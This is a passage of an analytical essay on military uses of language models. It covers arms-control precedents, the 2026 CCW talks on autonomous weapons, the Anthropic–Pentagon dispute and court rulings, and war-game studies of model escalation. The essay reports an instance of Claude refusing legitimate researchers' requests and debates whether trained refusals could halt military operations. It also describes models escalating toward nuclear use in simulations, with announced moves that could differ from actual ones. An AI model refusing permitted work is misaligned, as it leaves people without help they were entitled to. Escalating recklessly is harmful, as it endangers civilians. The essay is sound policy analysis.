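The rules that held best banned weapons armies could do without. Commanders could stop an infantryman without blinding him, and gas slowed down the side that used it. American leaders do not see LLMs as dispensable, whatever the true advantage turns out to be. But they may well see particular functions as dispensable, such as ordering a nuclear strike, which no general needs an LLM to do.

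The use of an LLM is harder to detect than the use of a blinding laser or a chemical weapon. A doctor can recognise a burned retina and a chemist can find traces of sarin in soil, but a building that a commander bombed on an LLM's advice looks the same as one he bombed on an analyst's advice, so the survivors have no evidence that an LLM was involved. Journalists do sometimes find out. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. But such reporting depends on a free press and officials who are willing to talk. A government that has both could reasonably worry that a ban would bind it more tightly than its rivals, an objection nobody could make to the laser protocol.

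The threat of retaliation in kind is also weaker. If one army breaks an agreement and uses LLMs to pick targets, its enemy can start doing the same, removing the advantage. That might deter a state that expects a long contest with an equal. As with gas, however, the threat does not protect those who cannot retaliate in kind, such as a militia or a poor country without comparable software. It also does not protect civilians endangered by a misidentified target.

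Schelling's point about simple rules raises an even harder problem. "No LLMs in the armed forces" is as clear as "no gas", but office use is already too widespread for such a ban. "No LLMs in targeting" is closer to "some gas", because officers could argue for months about whether targeting includes translating an intercepted phone call, summarising a week of drone reports or ranking 30 buildings by likely importance. If an army made a mistake near the boundary, the other side might also think it was deliberate, as happened in August 1940.

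Most earlier bans cover physical objects, so a state can show that it has complied by destroying them, for example by blowing up its mines in front of journalists. It can't do the same with the LLMs it uses for fighting and still keep a chatbot for its recruiters, because the same model may serve both purposes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to solving this problem. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it was also used as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. The Convention therefore allows toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and only in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. A rule for LLMs could also restrict purposes, allowing a model for supply work but forbidding its use for target selection. The limits on types and quantities are harder to copy. An inspector who finds a thousand tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient at a small pesticide plant knows that something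 is wrong, but a model licensed for supply work has no comparable quantity that would reveal its use for target selection.

Supporters of restraint can reply, with some justification, that neither the 1925 Protocol nor the laser protocol provided for routine inspections. Armies followed both mostly because they disliked the weapons, saw little gain in them or feared the consequences. A rule on LLMs might survive for the same reasons if officers came to distrust the software for a certain task. It would help if states agreed on the rule early, as they did with lasers, before whole staffs depend on the software. It is too late for that with intelligence summaries, but probably not with nuclear launch, and perhaps not with systems that choose targets and fire without human intervention.

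### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

Systems that choose and fire are the subject of the only treaty talks close to this field. They take place under the CCW, the 1980 convention that produced the laser protocol and now has 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, says that the CCW has produced no new law regulating a weapon for 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up explosives after a war.)

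Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the group of governmental experts, told a preparatory meeting that the group had met for 30 days over three years (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September. The dates probably differ because the chair proposed to "stop the clock" on that last Friday, according to a United Nations transcript.

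The report contains "elements of an instrument", or building blocks for a possible agreement. In den Bosch listed a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, an affirmation that IHL applies to them, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what such control might involve. It would have had states limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks that a system could carry out on its own.

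The final version dropped the draft's references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weaker wording. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but still called the result a solid basis for negotiation.

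The 128 states agreed to the text partly because it imposes no new obligations on them. A few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that the word "must" in the text only restates duties a state already has, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), by contrast, called the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions.

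### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. It had the support of 163 states. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the five votes against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

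That is a very large majority, but the committee can only make recommendations. In the same month, Jiji Press reports, it passed a resolution seeking the abolition of nuclear weapons with 150 votes, the 33rd year in a row that such a resolution had passed. Nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons despite these resolutions.

The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

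Support for this had grown fast. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later, 76 supported negotiations, and halfway through the conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These counts measure slightly different commitments, but 98 is still far below the 163 states that had voted for the resolution in October. Some of the difference must be governments that favour talks without favouring a treaty.

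Russia and the United States both opposed a binding agreement but behaved differently. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could bring humanitarian benefits, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of them. In Geneva it blocked formal sessions for much of the week by objecting to observers such as the European Union, according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept while refusing to commit to a treaty.

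Two EU diplomats named Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as further opponents of binding rules. France proposed a document with some binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told reporters that some governments were "hiding behind Russia". Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

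The conference finished early on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to the "elaboration" of an international instrument. According to Anews, the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The mandate does not mention a legally binding instrument.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Her positive view has some basis. The previous review conference, in 2021, only let the experts continue their work, with no concrete goal. The mandate that followed in 2023 covered "elements" of an instrument. Now the parties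 have agreed to produce the instrument itself and have set a date for it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reported, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the points still in dispute. Austria's argument seems stronger, because the parties will again decide by consensus in 2028 and nothing in the new mandate gives Russia or the United States a reason to change its position. Unless one of them does so for other reasons, a non-binding document seems the most likely result.

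Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with mines, either through the General Assembly or on their own. Diplomats objected in 2021 that a ban means little if the countries that make the weapons don't join. The mine treaty suggests they were too pessimistic, at least about peacetime, because states removed tens of millions of mines under it even though the United States, China and Russia never joined. The objection is stronger for LLMs because the heaviest known military user is the United States, whereas millions of mines belonged to states that were willing to join.

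### Why most LLM advice falls outside the talks

Even if the Geneva negotiations succeed, they would leave most military uses of LLMs untouched. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. The planning software in Palantir's demonstration falls outside this description both because it has no weapon attached and because a commander chooses among its plans. It would still fall outside the description if the commander approved every plan without reading it.

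The description has become narrower on one point. An earlier version covered systems that "select and engage" a target. Adding "identify" excludes a weapon that leaves identification to a person, even if it then selects and attacks the target by itself. Reaching Critical Will reports that the proposal to add the word was among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session.

The description is quite broad in another respect, because it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair put this on record before the group adopted its report. The laser protocol, by contrast, depends on what a weapon was designed to do. Capability is the better test for LLMs, because nobody designs a general chatbot to attack people, so a rule about design would never apply. If an army connects an AI agent to armed drones and the agent can find, choose and fire on targets on its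 own, the description should cover the whole system, even if standing orders require an officer to approve each shot.

There is also an exception, which LLMs could widen. The chair explained that a weapon does not count if it attacks a "specific group of targets" that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, but does if they name only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack. Ireland's delegate called the exception a loophole, because an officer's judgement about a group of vehicles becomes more outdated the longer and further the weapon travels.

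An LLM might propose a list of 40 vehicles, which an officer approves in one minute and autonomous drones then attack. It is unclear whether the officer has "determined" this group. If approving the list is enough, the drones fall outside the description because of a judgement that counts as human but came mostly from the LLM. The wording that Bangladesh and others preferred, "a group of specific targets", would have made clear that a person must decide on each target in the group, but not how much thought the person must give to each one.

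One deleted provision came closer than the others to covering decision support. According to IANS, it would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Because it belonged to a document on autonomous weapons, it probably would not have covered a staff officer reading a chatbot's suggestions. IHL already governs the attack that follows from those suggestions, but the talks add nothing to that law. Wider uses of AI came up mainly on the margins of the September session. The programme from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a lunchtime event with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title.

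### Pledges outside the treaty

Governments have discussed military AI as a whole, including decision support, in forums that make no binding rules. The largest is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 and has also made two arrangements with China.

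| Undertaking | Who joined | Who did not | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia | Yes, in general terms |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, led by the United States | China, Russia | Yes, explicitly |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia | Yes |
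| US–China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | The United States and China | Every other state | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | The United States, China, Russia | Yes |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | Every other state | No limits announced |

The Political Declaration is the most useful of these for an officer who works with an LLM. Its signatories promise to define what each system is for, test it for that use, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and train people to recognise automation bias. It does not forbid any use, and no one checks whether signatories comply. The first version, of February 2023, also said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final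 version, of November 2023, left this out. The word "informing" would have covered an LLM that summarises warning data for a president.

The REAIM summits have lost support. China signed the document in The Hague but not the one in Seoul, and by February 2026 neither the United States nor China would sign. The documents are voluntary and create no legal duty, so the refusals suggest that the two states with the largest military AI programmes now see a disadvantage even in stating principles. This weakens the case that states can begin with voluntary commitments and make them binding later.

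The General Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. The resolution affirmed that international law applies and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have the advantage of including both main competitors. Their 2024 statement on nuclear use was one sentence long and required no inspectors. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If one side's software caused an attack that its leaders had not intended, such a channel could help them say so quickly and perhaps be believed. London and Berlin had no such means in 1940. During the Geneva conference in November, American delegates said that Presidents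 Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week, according to Antena 3. Washington still declined to accept a binding treaty on these weapons.

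## A supplier's limits on military use and how the Pentagon answered them

An LLM supplier that sets limits on military use might restrain an army sooner than a treaty would. In 2026 Anthropic kept two such limits despite opposition from the Pentagon, its largest potential military customer.

### Earlier company bans

By then Google, OpenAI and Meta had loosened their own bans. Google adopted its ban in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Maven. The ban also covered surveillance that breached international norms. Google let its Maven contract lapse, but other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. Google dropped the ban on 4 February 2025.

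OpenAI had given up its general ban on military use on 10 January 2024. Meta opened Llama to American national-security agencies and their contractors on 4 November 2024, days after press reports about ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on Llama. All three companies dropped their commitments simply by publishing a new web page.

### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysing foreign intelligence and even offensive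 cyber operations, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

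Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary of war for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and essential to the Pentagon.

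Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*, Associated Press).

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Michael was still negotiating, and on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

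### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to contest a decision under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, before Lin in San Francisco. That case also covered the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced online.

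Congress wrote the section 3252 power in 2010, when it worried that a global market in information technology exposed military systems to attack. The power concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond before the penalties took effect.

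FASCSA has a similar list that ends differently. It covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, as quoted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean malicious manipulation because it comes at the end of such a list. On 25 September, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel rejected that reading and upheld the designation. The third, Karen Henderson, dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malice.

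| | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the failed contract talks |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The different wording explains only the disagreement about motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none, so the rulings are compatible on that point. On speech and fair procedure, the two courts considered much the same events and reached opposite conclusions.

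Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael, in the four-page memo that justified the section 3252 designation, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority saw the dispute as a buyer rejecting a supplier over a contract term the buyer considered essential. It also resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and accepted that the Pentagon had to act quickly, since the war with Iran began within days. Lin saw no such urgency, because the Pentagon decides when any new Anthropic model goes into service and so could have let the company respond first.

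Her view is more convincing on the wider bans. Stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military does not protect a military system, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to order it. The majority's view fits the narrower exclusion better, because the Pentagon might well have dropped a supplier over this clause even if Amodei had kept quiet. But it does not explain why the Pentagon had accepted the same limits since 2024 without calling them a security risk.

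The Pentagon needed only one designation to remain in force. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued, calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

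On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

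The designation's reach is still uncertain. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not yet posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

### The case for a tool without a supplier's limits

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The danger grows as a headquarters relies more on an LLM. If 20 people with software have replaced a much larger staff, as a Palantir engineer claimed for Maven, too few people remain to do the work by hand when the software declines a request.

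Officers also can't stop in the middle of an attack to ask a company for permission. Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Another argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove Anthropic's executives.

The evidence that Claude might fail in this way was much weaker than the argument. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on two incidents. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at another agency, which Lin identifies as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit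 treated the question as a claim that the operation would break Anthropic's terms. But Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use.

Michael had also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. The government later abandoned this claim. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the requests, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

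A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, and no test can cover every request an officer might make. This risk is real but not limited to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't inspect them as it would hardware. A confident false answer could also ruin an operation as thoroughly as a refusal. The argument about depending on a supplier is therefore strong, but it mostly supports keeping several suppliers and staff who can work without any of them. Removing two clauses from Anthropic's contract would not make Claude, or a rival's model, more dependable.

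### The case for letting a supplier set limits

Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it knows a good deal about how the model fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess how the Pentagon runs operations. The company thought Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, a judgment that is hard to dismiss because LLMs often state falsehoods with confidence. A limit based on reliability is like a helicopter's passenger rating, which the manufacturer sets without claiming a veto over military operations.

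The comparison also shows what bothered the Pentagon. A commander in an emergency can put an eleventh passenger on the helicopter and answer for it afterwards, but Anthropic wanted a contractual ban. The Pentagon also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, because the company cannot directly see how military users employ Claude. A limit based on reliability should end when the model becomes reliable enough. Amodei seemed to accept this in his public statement, since he referred to what "today's technology" can safely do.

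Anthropic's case on surveillance, by contrast, was only partly technical. The company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That argument may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the law should forbid, and building a language model does not give a company special authority to make it.

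Anthropic's supporters also make an argument that does not depend on who is right about either use. Seventeen former national-security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", MeriTalk reported. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company that found a dangerous weakness in its model could reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safer, and the armed forces would then discover the weakness while using the model.

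This is still a prediction. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, but nobody has pointed to a company that removed a safeguard because of the Anthropic case. Google, OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their rules before it began. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a supply-chain risk.

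On the other side, a think tank aligned with Trump has used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI to support the Pentagon, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). If courts accept that argument, being candid about risk would hurt a company's business, which is close to what the former officials fear.

### What the refusal stopped

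There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented either of the uses it objected to. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for them, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the clauses blocked nothing the Pentagon had planned, and the dispute was over who has the right to decide. If the Pentagon did want those uses, the clauses gave weak protection, because Anthropic could not detect or prevent a breach.

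The Pentagon's response kept Claude out of far more work than Anthropic had refused. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also claimed that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would go beyond the two refusals in the court record.

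Other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon in Anthropic's place. OpenAI had its agreement on the day of the ban, and by May seven companies had agreed to run their systems on classified networks. By October, Palantir's technology chief was saying that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI. The change took months, and the Pentagon still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. A supplier whose model already runs in military systems therefore has some leverage, but only until the military finishes installing a replacement.

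It is less clear whether the new suppliers will provide what Anthropic refused. Hegseth's January instruction requires them to accept any lawful use. OpenAI apparently agreed on some kind of "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he runs OpenAI's main competitor, so his opinion is not strong evidence. Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to change suppliers for ordinary military work, but there is no public evidence that any company's LLM has been used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

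Suppliers can block a use only if every company with a good enough model refuses it. If five companies could do the job and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, which might make their employers more likely to refuse too. But a company that agrees while its rivals refuse can quickly win their contracts, as OpenAI's deal shows.

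A supplier has more power when nobody else offers an equivalent product. In April, weeks after the designations, the White House was discussing collaboration on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports. The government evidently found it easier to boycott Anthropic where it had substitutes. But such an advantage seldom lasts long in this industry because competitors catch up.

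Refusing is also easier for a company with many civilian customers. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lin's injunction had protected it from the wider bans since March, so the listing does not show that a company could survive those bans in full. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would probably have failed before the first ruling.

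A supplier can limit military use through a contract or by training its model to refuse certain requests. A contract clause does not interrupt an operation, but it depends on the customer's honesty. Trained refusals are harder to evade, but commanders have most reason to fear them because they could interrupt an operation. Even a complete victory for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would not settle the question of limits, because, as Lin acknowledged, the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Suppliers can warn about what their models do badly and decline to take part, but a lasting ban on either use would have to bind the Pentagon whichever company it buys from.

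## Experiments on the models in war games and targeting tests

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare. Outsiders can't test that claim on a military system, but since 2024 researchers have tested commercial models in two ways. In war games, LLMs play governments in an invented crisis, and researchers record how far the conflict escalates. In targeting tests, researchers ask models to choose what to attack or to mark targets in pictures.

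### How a model plays a crisis

Many later researchers adapted the game that Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues designed for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how it works. The same LLM plays eight countries, each with its own history and goals, for 14 simulated days. Each day, the LLM gets a written account of the world for each country and picks that country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another LLM call then summarises the consequences, and the next day starts from that summary.

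Each action carries a fixed number of points. Opening peace talks or disarming scores −2, while a nuclear attack scores 60. The researchers average the scores across countries and runs into one measure of how much a model escalates. These weights are a judgement, and they strongly affect the result. A country would have to open peace talks 30 times to offset one nuclear attack, so a single strike can dominate its score.

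Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated early, and none de-escalated over the 14 days of the game. They built up their arsenals and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Escalation came in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model whose developer had not trained it further on people's rankings of its answers, which suggests that such training reduces escalation.

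*Human vs. machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a human comparison by giving LLMs and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario. Developers have since replaced all these models several times, so the 2024 experiments are now useful mostly for their method. Most of the later experiments lack a human comparison.

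### Whether users can make a model escalate less

Elbaum and Panter thought the alarm over the 2024 results was premature because the researchers had not tried to control the models. The pair reran the Rivera game from its calm starting point with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that they expected to escalate quickly because its developer had given it little safety training.

They tried two remedies that need no technical skill. The first was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. The second was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation, another told the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary, and a third told it to write down ways to de-escalate.

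| Change to the model or its instructions | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Note on balancing objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Note on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

These are large effects for so little effort. The note on de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, though there were few to begin with. The unmodified model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each game, or about six across all ten games (0.08 × 8 countries × 10 games = 6.4). Even with the best remedies, countries escalated over the 14 days, reaching a score of about 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without any change.

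Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. The second gap seems more serious to me for military advice, because a government that surrendered at the first threat would score very well on escalation.

 The calm starting point hides this problem, since no country in it has to respond to an invasion.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

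In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a more elaborate game for newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces an intended move and chooses its actual move, which may be different. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 options that range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option has a hidden number, such as 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for tactical nuclear use, 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 for full nuclear war. Software then compares the two moves and gives territory to the side that acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap. It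 also randomly makes some nuclear moves more extreme, to imitate accidents.

In 95 per cent of the games at least one side reached 450 or more on the scale. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the figure probably overstates actual use. A threat of a strategic strike ranks above a tactical strike, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would count even if it never used a nuclear weapon. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by raising moves that GPT-5.2 had set at 725 and 950.

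No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior greatly. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but in the eight games with a deadline it reached 450 or more every time and won six. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it far more cautious than it was in the games with deadlines.

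*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for one decision at a time instead of having them play a whole game. Jensen has argued for military use of LLMs, and some of his co-authors work for Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, so they have little reason to exaggerate the dangers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

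In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose a nuclear option in 8 per cent and 23 per cent of their answers, respectively. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

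The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked twice could therefore get a nuclear threat first and a diplomatic approach second. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably make the answers more uniform. But uniform answers aren't necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

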